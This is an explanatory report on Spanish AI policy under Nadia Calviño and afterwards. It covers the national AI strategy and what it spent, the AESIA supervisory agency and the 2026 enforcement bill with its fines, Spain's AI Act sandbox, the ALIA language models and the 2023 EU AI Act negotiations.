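# Nadia Calviño and AI policy: Spain's strategy, the AESIA agency and the EU AI Act

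## Who is Nadia Calviño, and what AI policy did the ministry set?

Nadia Calviño is a Spanish economist and civil servant who has led the European Investment Bank (EIB), the public bank of the EU's 27 member states, since 1 January 2024. Before that, she ran Spain's economy ministry for five and a half years. For most of that time, the ministry was also responsible for digital policy, including artificial intelligence. The ministry wrote Spain's first national AI strategy, created an agency to supervise AI (AESIA), and set up a test programme for the EU's AI Act before the Act became law.

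### Career and offices

Calviño was born in A Coruña in 1968. She took degrees in economics and law and became a career official in the economy ministry, where she worked on macroeconomic analysis, foreign trade and competition law, according to her EIB biography. She also served as a director-general at Spain's competition authority. In 2006 she moved to the European Commission and stayed for 12 years, first as a deputy director-general for competition and for financial services, then, from 2014 to 2018, as director-general for the EU budget. On 7 June 2018 she became minister of economy and business under Pedro Sánchez, the Socialist prime minister who had just come to power through a no-confidence vote. She belongs to no party. Sánchez promoted her to third deputy prime minister in January 2020, second in March 2021 and first in July 2021. She left the government on 29 December 2023.

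Calviño was responsible for AI for only part of her time as minister. She took it on 13 January 2020, when the economy ministry took over digital transformation and gained a new junior minister, the Secretary of State for Digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence. Carme Artigas held that post throughout Calviño's time in charge of the digital portfolio. Calviño gave up the portfolio on 21 November 2023, when Sánchez's next cabinet took office and José Luis Escrivá received a separate ministry for digital transformation. This was less than three weeks before the EU institutions reached their deal on the AI Act. Calviño kept economy, trade and enterprise for five more weeks.

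### The AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European law behind much of what the ministry did. The Commission proposed it in April 2021. It has been in force since 1 August 2024, and its duties apply in stages. Valle del Olmo (2022), then the ministry's deputy director-general for AI, stressed in *Estrategia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial. Desarrollo y regulación* that the proposal regulated uses of AI rather than the technology itself.

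The Act sorts those uses by risk. It bans a few, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. High-risk systems, such as software that sifts job applications, must meet strict requirements on data quality, human oversight and similar matters before they go on the market. Some other systems are subject to transparency rules. For example, anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is one. The large majority of systems have none of these obligations. The final text also includes separate duties, absent from the 2021 proposal, for general-purpose AI models such as the large language models behind chatbots.

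The EU AI Act grew out of product safety rules, and enforcement works much as it does for toys or lifts. Each member state must name at least one market surveillance authority, which checks whether AI systems obey the rules. Spain created AESIA for that job before the Act required such a body. Later, in March 2025, the cabinet approved a first draft of the Spanish law that adapts national rules to the Act (ESMARTCITY, 2025).

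### The 2020 strategy

Spain's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy (ENIA) predates the European Commission's proposal for the AI Act by four months. The idea came from outside Calviño's ministry, in the science ministry's 2019 research strategy for AI, which recommended a broader national one. Sánchez presented ENIA on 2 December 2020, with Calviño among the ministers present, according to *Pedro Sánchez presents National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (La Moncloa, 2020), a press release from the prime minister's office.

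The full text, which La Moncloa (2020) also published, treats AI as a way to change the economy and public services, not only as a field of research. It has six pillars and 30 measures. The table shows one measure from each pillar and its status in May 2023, six months before the portfolio left Calviño's ministry. The status information comes from the Spanish government's *Informe sobre los avances en la Estrategia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2023).

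| Pillar | One of its measures | Position in May 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research and innovation (7 measures) | "Missions": grants for joint projects on large social problems | 50 million euros awarded to 5 projects |
| Skills and talent (4) | SpAIn Talent Hub, to attract and keep researchers | 18 million budgeted, call in preparation |
| Data and infrastructure (5) | More supercomputing capacity, quantum included | 22 million awarded for a first quantum computer |
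| AI in companies (4) | Grants for firms that bring AI into production | 105 million awarded to 217 firms |
| Public administration (5) | GobTechLab, an innovation laboratory for public services | Laboratory's own strategy still in draft |
| Ethics and law (5) | A national quality seal for AI | 4.3 million budgeted jointly with the AI Act test programme, in preparation |

The government promised 600 million euros of public money for 2021 to 2023. It set aside 330 million for AI and the data economy in the 2021 national budget alone. In addition to this money, there was a public-private venture fund called Next Tech.

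Nearly all of this depended on the EU's post-pandemic fund. ENIA became component 16 of the recovery plan, Spain's programme of reforms and investments under that fund. La Moncloa's *Componente 16 Estrategia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* gives the component 500 million euros, not 600 million: 299.6 million in 2021, 113.8 million in 2022 and 86.6 million in 2023. The total was 0.7% of the plan. The component leaves out much of the public administration pillar and the measures that belonged to the universities and education ministries, which presumably explains the missing 100 million. Officials kept ENIA as a separate component partly because the prime minister had presented it and partly, according to the document, to make communication easier.

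The investment forecasts deserve some suspicion. The strategy forecast that 600 million euros of public money would attract about 3,300 million of private investment, or five and a half euros for each public one, while the recovery plan used a ratio of three to one. A firmer target was to raise the share of Spanish companies using AI from under 15% to 25% by 2025.

### What Spain spent and delivered

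Beneficiaries had received 390 million of the 500 million euros by the time the government replaced the strategy in May 2024, according to the OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*. The remaining 110 million moved to the successor strategy. Spending 78% of the money is respectable for a programme that started from nothing in a pandemic. However, the OECD collected its information through a survey and interviews, not an audit.

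The money also seems to have gone out late. The government's May 2023 report lists budget lines worth 644 million euros, including money from other parts of the recovery plan. Only about 178 million euros, a little over a quarter, was in lines that the ministry had fully awarded, though some other lines had been partly awarded. The ethics and law pillar, which Spain became known for abroad, accounted for well under 1% of the total.

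The grants for companies moved fastest. In the missions call, each consortium needed a large firm as coordinator, a public research body and at least five small or medium-sized firms. The five winning consortia included 78 organisations working on farming, energy and medicine. The recovery plan had set aside around 100 million euros for this call, but the call offered only 50 million. Five more projects with regional governments, worth 68.5 million, followed. The other big call funded work closer to the market, with grants from 300,000 to 10 million euros. Small and medium-sized firms made up 69% of the winners, and just over half of the proposals came from outside the technology sector.

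Measures for research and universities took longer. The first on ENIA's list, a Spanish network of excellence in AI with 32 million euros, was still in preparation in May 2023, and the ministry was still finishing the selection when the OECD wrote its review. A scheme for university chairs co-funded by companies drew 133 expressions of interest in April 2022, opened its call that November, and produced 22 chairs. A planned national centre for neurotechnology in Madrid had 70 million euros of recovery money earmarked in 2023, though the OECD gives the initial funding as 40 million.

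It is much harder to say whether any of this changed how Spanish companies work. According to the OECD, Spain began to set performance indicators systematically for each initiative only "in recent years", so the early calls have good counts of euros and projects but little data on effects. One check is to compare AI adoption with the 25% target. La Moncloa's *Pedro Sánchez* (2025) summarises a January 2025 speech in which the prime minister said that 40% of large companies and 8% of small and medium-sized ones had started to use AI, and called this well above the European average. Since nearly all firms are small or medium-sized, the overall share must have been far closer to 8% than to 25% as the target year began. It was also below the plan's starting figure of "under 15%", which suggests that the two figures do not measure quite the same thing.

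Escrivá's ministry wrote the successor strategy. The Ministry for Digital Transformation's *The Government approves the Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2024* (2024) sets out three axes: computing power, language models and talent; use of AI in companies and the state; and transparent and ethical AI. The strategy provides 1,500 million euros for 2024 and 2025, on top of 600 million "already mobilized". About 1,050 million of the new money was for two general schemes to digitalise small firms and for the Next Tech fund. In August 2026 the Ministry for Digital Transformation (2026) put funding for the national strategy since 2020, including the 2024 reinforcement, at "more than 1,500 million", well below the 2,100 million total of the two earlier figures.

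Sánchez announced the newest policy, Plan IA360, on 21 September 2026. La Moncloa's *Pedro Sánchez anuncia el Plan IA360* (2026) describes it as a roadmap of actions for the following 12 months, and Euronews' *Sánchez pide poner límites a la IA y señala a los "tecno-oligarcas"* (2026) lists more supervision, aid for small firms and changes in education. Europa Press' *Sánchez anuncia un bono de 600 millones* (2026) reports that on the same day he promised 600 million euros in vouchers to help small firms and the self-employed adopt AI.

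### The Charter of Digital Rights

Measure 28 of ENIA was a charter of digital rights, and the government adopted one in July 2021. It ranges widely, from net neutrality to the right of employees to switch off after work. It also has a section on AI. That section opens, as Clásicas y Modernas (2023), a Spanish association for women's equality in culture, summarised it, with a people-centred approach and a ban on discrimination. In full, its provisions come to this:

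- AI must put the person and the person's inalienable dignity at the centre, pursue the common good and do no harm.
- Nobody may suffer discrimination from decisions, uses of data or processes that rely on AI.
- AI systems need transparency, auditability, explainability, traceability, human oversight and governance, and people must be able to find and understand the information about them.
- Systems must be accessible, usable and reliable.
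- People may ask for a human to supervise and step in, and may challenge automated decisions that affect them personally or financially.

Another section deals with public authorities. Citizens should get plain-language reasons for decisions an authority makes digitally, and human officials make discretionary decisions unless a law provides otherwise with proper safeguards.

*España adopta la Carta de Derechos Digitales* (2021), an official note from the Ministry of Consumer Affairs, describes the Charter of Digital Rights as a frame of reference for future laws and public policy, with no legal force of its own. According to the introduction to the November 2020 draft, made available by ANABAD (2020), a federation of archivists and librarians, the purpose was to spell out existing fundamental rights for digital settings and describe some auxiliary ones, without discovering new ones.

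A strong objection to the Charter is that it changes little. Its most concrete item is the right to human intervention, which an ordinary person might use against a bank or a benefits office. But the EU's data protection regulation had already given people a binding right to human intervention, and to contest the outcome, when a fully automated decision has serious effects. The Charter's version is broader but has no legal force.

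The reply is that a charter of this kind works through later rules, and later Spanish decrees on AI do refer to it. Those references have some value, since lawmakers who cite a list of principles have at least had to look at it. But a citation in a decree gives no legal claim to someone refused a loan by an algorithm. The AI Act, not the Charter, made oversight, transparency and traceability enforceable requirements for high-risk systems. Valle del Olmo rated the Charter's international importance as "superlative" and called it the first of its kind among the member states. However, he was describing his own department's work, and Portugal's parliament had passed a charter of digital rights as a law two months earlier.

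### Spanish for machines: the New Language Economy, MarIA and ALIA

Under ENIA, Spain also aims to lead the world in AI tools for the Spanish language. In March 2022 the government backed this aim with a large investment programme, the "New Language Economy".

A language model learns by predicting text, so its command of a language depends on how much text in that language it has processed. With less text, it makes more mistakes in grammar and idiom and picks up fewer facts about the places where people speak the language. Models also cut text into fragments before processing it, and a system tuned to English cuts other languages into more fragments, which makes each request slower and more expensive. Developers don't notice errors in languages that have few tests.

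In 2024, the Ministry for Digital Transformation said that Spanish and Spain's co-official languages made up less than 5% of the data used to train existing models, although Spanish ranks fourth in the world by number of speakers and second by use online, according to 2025 figures from La Moncloa. Catalan, Galician and especially Basque are at a greater disadvantage because they have far fewer speakers and far less text online.

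The programme's headline budget was 1.1 billion euros of public money, with the aim of attracting another billion from private investors, according to the OECD, which notes that it also covered matters beyond AI. The AI part was small. The Spanish government listed 66.6 million euros of AI initiatives under the programme in May 2023, about 6% of the total, and 43.3 million of that was still "in definition". What the ministry had actually awarded came to some 14 million:

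- 7.5 million for collections of text and speech in Catalan, Basque, Galician and Valencian, as raw material for voice assistants, translation and chatbots in public services;
- 5 million for a project of the Royal Spanish Academy, whose partner organisations agreed to follow the Academy's criteria for good Spanish in their assistants and search engines;
- 1.3 million for a centre at the distance-learning university UNED to measure how far language technology in Spanish trails technology in English.

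The measuring centre was the cheapest item and perhaps the most useful, because without it nobody can tell whether the other spending narrows the gap.

Spain's first public language models predate the programme. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center released MarIA in 2021, with money from the Secretary of State's existing plan for language technologies. It trained the models on 570 gigabytes of cleaned text from Spanish websites that the National Library had archived between 2009 and 2019. The models were fairly small and belonged to the generation before ChatGPT. Some produced text, and others were mainly meant to be adapted for tasks such as sorting documents or picking out names.

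The government moved to a modern language model after Calviño had left. In April 2024 Escrivá signed a memorandum with IBM on models built natively in Spanish and the co-official languages, according to Newsbook's *IBM firma un acuerdo con el Gobierno* (2024). In its new strategy a month later, the government named the model family ALIA and promised first results by the end of that summer. Sánchez announced the models' release on 20 January 2025. By then, La Moncloa reported, work had begun on two pilots: an internal chatbot for the Tax Agency and a tool to help family doctors detect heart failure earlier.

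The ministry based its case for ALIA on the share of its training text in Spanish and the co-official languages, which was more than 20%, compared with under 5% in other models. A higher share should help, but it is a weak guide to quality because the amount of text also matters. A model trained on 15 trillion words, 5% of them Spanish, has processed 750 billion Spanish words, while one trained on 3 trillion words, 20% of them Spanish, has processed 600 billion. A public model is more likely to fill a gap in Basque or Galician, because commercial developers have less reason to collect text in those languages.

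## What was AESIA created to do, and what can it do now?

AESIA, the Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence, was legally established in September 2023 and began work in June 2024. So far it has mostly provided advice and training, because the law that would let it fine companies was still in parliament in August 2026.

### From budget law to decree

In Spain, a state agency needs an act of parliament before the government can set it up by decree. The 2022 budget law authorised the government to promote such an act and gave the future agency 5 million euros. Parliament then provided for AESIA's creation in the start-ups law of 21 December 2022. On 22 August 2023, the cabinet approved Royal Decree 729/2023, which created the agency and contains its statute. Calviño and the finance minister, María Jesús Montero, jointly proposed the decree.

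The AI Act was still under negotiation at that point. The preamble to *Real Decreto 729/2023, de 22 de agosto* (BOE, Spain's official gazette, 2023) gives two main reasons for not waiting. The Commission's proposal would require every member state to choose a supervisory authority, and the government wanted to be ready. AESIA was also part of a reform that Spain had promised in its recovery plan. The cabinet had put the decree on an urgent track in June 2023.

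The recovery plan was probably the more pressing reason, because Spain had already made commitments to the Commission in return for recovery money, while the AI Act was not yet law and imposed no deadline. Creating the agency early carried the risk that the final Act would require a different kind of agency, which is more or less what happened.

### What the statute covers

Under the statute, AESIA supervises AI systems, advises companies and public bodies, raises awareness and runs training. It also inspects and sanctions, to the extent that European law gives it those tasks. The health ministry and the medicines agency remain responsible for medicines and medical devices, and the labour ministry and its inspectorate remain responsible for working conditions. So if a hospital buys diagnostic software or a delivery company uses an algorithm to set shifts, AESIA shares oversight with other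 authorities and may not be the main authority.

Only one of the twelve powers listed in AESIA's statute covers supervision and sanction, and another is a catch-all for future tasks. The other ten concern support and promotion, including test environments, energy-efficient AI, the removal of gender bias, training, studies of social impact, partnerships with companies and "dynamising" the market. Neither of the agency's two subdirectorates has "inspection" in its name. One is responsible for reports and test infrastructure, and the other for certification, trends, coordination and training.

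In 2023 there were no AI Act duties to enforce, so the government planned voluntary supervision until European law applied. Companies could ask for a quality seal as evidence that they had designed a system responsibly, which ENIA had already promised. A voluntary seal can help careful companies stand out, but careless companies won't apply for it.

### Who controls the agency?

The Secretary of State for Digitalisation and AI chairs AESIA. The governing council has nine members: the chair, the agency's director, four officials from what was then Calviño's ministry, one official each from the finance and industry ministries, and one outside expert. The minister appoints the members other than the chair. The chair and the four officials form a majority, and the chair breaks ties. The council hires and dismisses the director on the chair's proposal. AESIA moved with the digital portfolio in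 November 2023 and is now attached to the Ministry for Digital Transformation, as La Voz de Galicia's *La Agencia Española de Supervisión de Inteligencia Artificial se acerca a Lugo* (November 2026) noted.

AESIA is hard to call independent because its chair is a junior minister whose job includes promoting AI, even though its statute provides for "technical independence" and full autonomy. The chair's ministry is also responsible for the ALIA language models, and AESIA may one day have to check public services that run on them.

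The AI Act requires national authorities to exercise their powers independently, as Congreso de los Diputados' *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (2026), a research dossier for members of parliament, also notes. The 2021 proposal asked only that countries organise their authorities to safeguard objectivity and impartiality. Spain wrote AESIA's statute while that weaker requirement was under discussion, so part of the problem comes from starting early.

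One defence of the current arrangement is that the Act requires authorities to use their powers independently, which does not necessarily mean being a separate institution, and many product safety authorities sit inside ministries. But the government has not relied on that argument. Its closest reply is a provision in its 2026 bill, the *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza*, published in the parliamentary gazette (Boletín Oficial de las Cortes Generales, 2026). The provision would turn AESIA into a different type of public body with "full organic and functional independence". Nobody could give the agency instructions on inspections or fines. Directors would have fixed terms, and the government could dismiss them only on grounds listed in advance.

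That would answer most of the objection, but the government only has to propose the new rules within six months of the law taking effect, not have them in force by then. The Secretary of State remains chair until they take effect. In what is close to an admission of the problem, the bill makes AESIA responsible for AI systems meant to influence elections only from the day the new rules on its legal status take effect. It sets no such condition for the other areas it assigns to AESIA.

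### How A Coruña won the seat

The government chose AESIA's city before parliament had passed the law providing for the agency, as the rules allowed. The cabinet opened the contest in September 2022 on a proposal from Calviño and the minister for territorial policy. Sixteen places applied, including Barcelona, Zaragoza, Palma and Tenerife. Two applicants, Onda and Sant Cugat del Vallès, missed the deadline and blamed technical problems with the ministry's website. The advisory commission on seats voted unanimously to accept their applications.

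Calviño's ministry then assessed the bids and rated three excellent: A Coruña, Alicante and Granada. On 5 December 2022 the commission recommended A Coruña, and the cabinet chose it the same day. The published opinion, in BOE's *Orden PCM/1203/2022, de 5 de diciembre* (2022), praises a building with five times the required space, good links by air and high-speed rail, the university's AI research and the city's help for relocating families. It also credits two local digital innovation hubs with generating 10% of all employment in Galicia, which is hard to believe.

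Calviño was born in A Coruña, and her ministry rated the bids. That is not evidence of favouritism, and the commission made the final recommendation. Still, an assessment by a body outside the ministry would have been easier to defend to the losing cities.

### A slow start

The decree required the governing council to be in place within three months, by early December 2023, and to appoint a director at its first meeting. The ministry, by then under Escrivá, named the council that December, but the agency didn't get its first director or begin work until June 2024, about six months late. Staff moved into the promised building, La Terraza, in February 2025. The agency had about 30 staff in August 2025, very few for a body that is supposed to supervise AI in schools, recruitment, public benefits and critical infrastructure across the country. A new director took over in December 2025.

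AESIA's public activities look a lot like the ten promotional items in its statute. In September 2026 it received officials from Poland and Lithuania and advised them on applying the AI Act as part of a European project, according to Código Cero's *A AESIA recibe na Coruña a delegacións de Polonia e Lituania* (2026). That month its director, Alberto Gago, met the rector of the local university to plan joint work on AI literacy and specialist training, according to Universidade da Coruña's *A UDC e a AESIA preparan proxectos comúns* (2026). In October he told companies that regulation should become a competitive advantage and not a barrier to innovation, according to Código Cero's *A AESIA alíase coas empresas para converter a IA nun motor* (2026). In November the agency took its "ideas laboratory" to Lugo, where staff explained basic concepts and the public could raise worries about AI.

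The agency also publishes guides to the AI Act based on Spain's test programme. All of this is useful, especially for small companies without lawyers, and other governments evidently value the advice. But none of it is enforcement, so it is little evidence of how AESIA would handle a company that refuses to cooperate.

### The 2026 bill

The government took public comments on the first draft of its AI law until 26 March 2025, as esmartcity.es reported. It approved the final bill 14 months later, on 26 May 2026. The bill designates the authorities that will enforce the AI Act in Spain and defines offences and fines. La Moncloa's slides, *Buen uso y gobernanza de la IA* (2026), describe AESIA as the "referee" among sectoral authorities, most of which already exist.

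| Authority | What it would supervise |
| --- | --- |
| AESIA | Bans on manipulation, exploiting vulnerable people, social scoring, and emotion recognition at work or school; high-risk AI in education, employment, critical infrastructure and most essential services; transparency duties; anything not assigned elsewhere |
| Data protection agencies, national and regional | Bans on scraping faces from the internet and on sorting people by sensitive traits from biometric data; most other biometric systems; migration, asylum and borders |
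| General Council of the Judiciary, which governs the judges | Bans on predicting crimes from a person's profile and on live facial recognition by police; high-risk AI in policing and courts |
| Bank of Spain and the securities regulator CNMV | Credit scoring by the firms they supervise |
| Directorate-General for Insurance | Risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance |
| Existing product safety authorities | AI in products such as lifts, toys and medical devices |

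There are practical reasons for this division. The Bank of Spain knows more about credit scoring than a new agency in A Coruña could learn in years. The AI Act also sets special conditions of independence for authorities that supervise AI in policing, borders and justice, and the government cites these as a reason for giving those areas to the data protection agencies and the judges' council. But the division makes supervision more complex, because a single system that analyses faces could fall under three different authorities, depending on who uses it and for what.

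AESIA is meant to coordinate the authorities and would chair a joint commission of all of them. It would be Spain's single contact point for the Commission and would run a single desk for complaints, which it would have to pass on to the right authority within ten working days. It would also publish every authority's fines. If a product safety authority reported that it lacked the staff, money or equipment to supervise AI, AESIA would take over that supervision.

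AESIA would have limited power in that last role, however. The joint commission's decisions would not bind the judges' council or any authority with independent status, and the other authorities would work by consensus. AESIA could not overrule the data protection agency if the two disagreed about a system.

The fines have four levels. For larger companies, the limit is the fixed sum or the share of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher:

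- up to 35 million euros or 7% for banned uses of AI
- up to 15 million or 3% for the other very serious offences, such as a provider's failure to report a serious incident
- up to 7.5 million or 1% for serious offences, which include most breaches of the rules for high-risk systems
- up to 500,000 euros or 0.5% for minor ones

Authorities may apply the lower of the two figures to small and medium-sized firms. In the worst cases, they could also order a company to withdraw a product or switch off a system.

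The third level is surprisingly mild. The AI Act allows fines of up to 15 million euros or 3% of turnover for most breaches of the high-risk rules, while the Spanish bill would lower these limits to 7.5 million euros or 1%. A company would also get 25% off for admitting responsibility and another 25% off for paying early. If a company with a turnover of 2 billion euros sold recruitment software without proper human oversight, the Act would allow a fine of up to 60 million euros. Under the Spanish bill, the maximum would be 20 million, or 10 million after both discounts.

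Under the bill, public bodies would not be fined, but the competent authority could reprimand them and order corrections, as the AI Act permits. This exemption matters because governments are responsible for some of the most sensitive uses of AI, such as decisions on benefits. The bill also leaves out general-purpose models, because the Commission supervises those. AESIA could act against a company that builds a recruitment tool on a large language model, but not against the model's developer for breaking the rules on models.

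### Can AESIA already fine anyone?

El Plural's September 2026 article *España tiene un inspector de la IA con poder para multar* reported that AESIA had had full power since August 2025 to impose fines of up to 35 million euros. This is an understandable confusion, because the AI Act's chapter on penalties began to apply in August 2025 and AESIA's statute mentions sanctions.

But the Act leaves each member state to set up its own penalty system, and Spain had not done so. AESIA's statute is only a decree, and the government writes in the explanatory text of its bill that only a rule with the rank of law can define offences, grade penalties and give an authority the power to impose them. It presents the bill as the way to do this.

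Parliament was still considering the bill in the summer of 2026. The bureau of the Congress, the lower house, sent it to the economy committee on 8 June and gave members until 30 June to propose amendments. The August dossier lists no vote on it. Until the bill becomes law, AESIA cannot fine anyone under the AI Act. Even then, it probably won't be able to punish earlier breaches, because the Spanish constitution rules out penalties for acts that were not an offence at the time. Meanwhile, the data protection agency can fine a company whose AI system misuses personal data, but only under data protection law.

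Germany, which had no agency like AESIA in 2023, passed its own law on authorities and fines on 28 July 2026.

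## How did Spain test and help to settle the AI Act before it was law?

Besides creating AESIA, Spain set up the EU's first regulatory sandbox for AI, a supervised programme in which organisations try out the AI Act's rules on real products. The sandbox ran late, and testing began after the Act had become law but before the duties being tested applied. Spain also chaired the EU governments' side of the talks that settled the Act in December 2023.

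### The plan of June 2022

Calviño and Thierry Breton, then the EU's commissioner for the internal market, opened the launch event in Brussels by video on 27 June 2022, according to CEN-CENELEC, two of Europe's standards bodies. The plan was for a few organisations to apply the draft rules, identify any difficulties, and help turn the experience into guides for others, mainly small firms.

The sandbox pilot was due to begin testing in October 2022, with results expected in the second half of 2023, during Spain's Council presidency. The European Commission's *First regulatory sandbox on Artificial Intelligence presented* (2022) gives a budget of about 4.3 million euros from Spain's recovery funds over roughly three years. Other member states could follow the pilot or join it.

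That timetable was unrealistic because the start-ups law, on which the government based its power to create the sandbox, only passed in December 2022, two months after the planned start. Calviño then proposed the detailed rules, Royal Decree 817/2023, which the cabinet approved on 7 November 2023. She signed the decree the next day, two weeks before giving up the digital portfolio. Spain had a caretaker government at the time, which was normally allowed to handle only routine business.

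### Who could take part

The preamble to *Real Decreto 817/2023, de 8 de noviembre* (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2023) took the EU governments' draft of November 2022 as the reference text because the Act was not yet final. The Secretary of State for Digitalisation and AI, not AESIA, ran the sandbox.

Any company or public body that put an AI system on the market or into use under its own name could apply, provided it had a base in Spain or belonged to a group whose lead member did. An organisation that only used a system had to join with the provider. Applicants could propose high-risk systems, general-purpose systems and foundation models, but the ministry would admit only one system per provider. The system also had to be ready for release by the end of the programme.

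The decree excluded military and national security systems, as well as systems that manipulate people subliminally, exploit vulnerable groups or score citizens on their behaviour in harmful ways. It also excluded live facial recognition by police in public places, except to find victims, prevent a specific and imminent threat, or find suspects of serious crimes. The same three exceptions became one of the hardest points in the EU negotiations.

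Officials scored applications on eleven criteria, including social or business impact, how explainable the algorithm was, the quality of the technical report, and alignment with the Charter of Digital Rights. Start-ups and small firms earned credit for their size, and the ministry wanted a mix of risks and levels of maturity. In the first call, innovation or technical complexity counted for 20% of the marks, as the law professor Deirdre Ahern noted in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025).

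### A hiring tool in the sandbox

An invented example makes the steps easier to follow. A company in Valencia with 20 employees sells software for ranking job applications. The decree lists software that filters applications or evaluates candidates as a high-risk use, so the company can apply, and its small size helps its application.

Once admitted, the company agrees a plan with the ministry for meeting the eight requirements in Article 11 of the decree (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2023). The right-hand column shows what each requirement might mean for the invented tool.

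| Requirement | In the hiring tool |
| --- | --- |
| Risk management system | The company lists ways the ranking could harm people, such as marking down career breaks, and how it will prevent them |
| Data quality | It checks whether past hiring decisions in the training data favoured men |
| Technical documentation | It describes the design, the data and the tests, and keeps the description up to date |
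| Automatic logs | The software records each ranking so that someone can trace it later |
| Transparency, without discriminatory bias | A recruiter can see why one candidate ranks above another |
| Instructions for use | The manual explains what the tool does badly, for instance with foreign qualifications |
| Human oversight | A recruiter can overrule the ranking |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | The tool gives consistent results and resists tampering |

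The company then checks the tool against the agreed plan, checks its own quality management system, and submits the documentation to the ministry. If the officials are satisfied, the company presents its self-assessment to them and defends it. If they find problems, for example gaps in the logs, the company gets three months to fix them, and the officials can ask for specific tests. If it still falls short, it has to leave.

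In the last stage, monitoring after release, the company has to collect information on how the tool performs in use, for example whether employers shortlist noticeably fewer women than before. If the tool was already on sale, the company can limit this monitoring to one or a few customers.

Participants got guidance, personal advice and regular meetings with officials and the other participants, but quite a lot was missing:

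- They received no payment, in money or in kind.
- They had no exemption from other laws, including data protection and employment law. A medical device, for example, would still need its usual approval.
- Their self-assessment had no effect outside the sandbox. They left with a document confirming that they had taken part and an evaluation of their results.
- They were liable for harm that resulted from a breach of the rules or from their own fault. If the Valencia company negligently skipped its bias checks and candidates suffered as a result, it would have to compensate them.

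The AI Act later added some protection for sandbox participants in general. Authorities can't fine them under the Act if they follow the agreed plan and official guidance in good faith. Authorities must also take the sandbox's final report into account when assessing the product. But as Ahern points out, participants get no presumption that their system complies, unlike companies that follow the EU's official technical standards once those exist.

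### What the sandbox produced

The ministry, which Calviño had left by then, opened the first call for applications in late December 2024 and received 44. It selected 12 systems, and testing began on 3 April 2025, two and a half years later than first planned and eight months after the AI Act entered into force.

All 12 were high-risk systems, although the decree had also allowed foundation models. They included a credit-scoring tool, facial recognition, age verification, software that transcribes emergency calls, an early warning system for crowds, and a system that monitors patients by telephone. Another, similar to the invented example above, checks job applications against the job's requirements.

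Eleven systems had completed the programme when it closed on 12 June 2026, according to the Ministry for Digital Transformation and Public Service's *Government successfully concludes Europe's first artificial intelligence sandbox* (2026). The ministry had also published technical guides to the high-risk requirements, and it had improved the guides during the tests.

The completion rate is weak evidence that the rules are workable, because the ministry chose fairly mature systems, coached the participants and judged the results itself. The number of applications is more informative. Almost four applicants competed for each place, with no money or certificate on offer, which suggests that companies wanted help with the Act.

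The guides matter more than the 11 diplomas because other companies can use them as practical guidance until the official EU standards for high-risk AI, which are late, arrive. They can't offer the legal security of a standard, and companies may have to redo some work once the standards are out. If the programme spent its whole planned budget, it cost around 390,000 euros per completed system, which would be poor value if only the participants benefited.

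### The risk of 27 different readings

The AI Act requires every member state to have access to a sandbox, but leaves much of the design to them. Ahern argues that this could lead states to interpret what is supposed to be a single law in different ways. For example, Spanish officials might tell a company that its hiring tool needs a full record of every ranking, while officials elsewhere accept a monthly summary. Companies could then shop around for the easiest sandbox, and similar products would reach the same market after different levels of scrutiny.

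Spain's early start made this risk somewhat larger because it wrote its decree around one side's draft, but the decree committed the ministry to updating the technical documents as the negotiations changed the text. It also required all communication in Spanish, which fits poorly with the original hope of a pan-European sandbox.

Ahern proposes common rules rather than a single central sandbox. The Commission and the AI Board, where all member states have a seat, would set these rules quickly and make national authorities share what they learn, including the final reports. This seems right, and the EU has since moved in that direction. Amendments from July 2026 strengthen cooperation between sandboxes, extend the Commission's power to set rules for how countries run them, and allow an EU-level sandbox for the AI systems that the Commission supervises directly. Common rules will only help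 if authorities also compare actual decisions, because most disagreements will be about details like the logs of a hiring tool.

### The negotiations of 2023

When Spain took over the Council presidency on 1 July 2023, all three EU institutions had a position on the AI Act. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *EU Institutions reached agreement on AI Act* lists the Commission's proposal of April 2021, the governments' text of 25 November 2022 and Parliament's amendments of 14 June 2023. The governments' text, dated five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, left the detailed requirements for general-purpose AI to a later decision, whereas Parliament wanted duties for foundation models in the Act itself. Parliament also wanted a complete ban on live facial recognition in public places, while the governments wanted exceptions for the police.

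By late October, negotiators were moving towards a tiered approach, with light duties for all foundation models and heavier ones for the most powerful. Then France, Germany and Italy objected. In a joint paper in November, they argued that the Act should regulate uses of AI, and that codes of conduct, with no penalties at first, would be enough for the models themselves. They feared that strict rules would hold back European developers such as Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany.

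This seriously threatened the deal. The Council needed at least 15 countries with 65% of the EU's population to approve the Act. France, Germany and Italy together have almost half the population, and blocking a law takes four countries, so they needed only one more.

On 1 December the member states' ambassadors approved a revised negotiating mandate for Spain, but foundation models were still unresolved, as Agence Europe's *Member States approve Presidency of EU Council's revised negotiating mandate* reported. Some governments doubted that a deal was possible in the next round, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Spanish Presidency of EU Council confident of reaching an agreement*.

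The final trilogue began on the afternoon of 6 December. The first session lasted 22 hours, and Breton announced the deal just before midnight on Friday 8 December, according to Daily Times' *Europe reaches a deal on the world's first comprehensive AI rules*. The Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act* (2023), a press release dated 9 December, called the talks a three-day "marathon".

On foundation models, Parliament got binding rules, and the final Act kept the tiered approach. All developers of general-purpose models must document them, publish a summary of the training content and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Duties are lighter for open-source models. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

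The governments got the exceptions they wanted for police, who may use live facial recognition to search for certain victims, prevent threats such as terrorist attacks and find people suspected of serious crimes, normally with prior approval from a court or independent authority. In return, Parliament won several bans missing from the original proposal. They cover emotion recognition at work and in schools, mass scraping of facial images, some predictive policing, and systems that use biometric data to sort people by sensitive traits such as religion or sexual orientation.

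### What was Calviño's part in the deal?

Carme Artigas, the Secretary of State, negotiated for the Council. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* records that she appeared with Breton and Parliament's two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, at the press conference after the talks. CBN's *EU Council and Parliament strike deal on first AI rules* quotes Artigas, not Calviño, calling the deal "a historical achievement".

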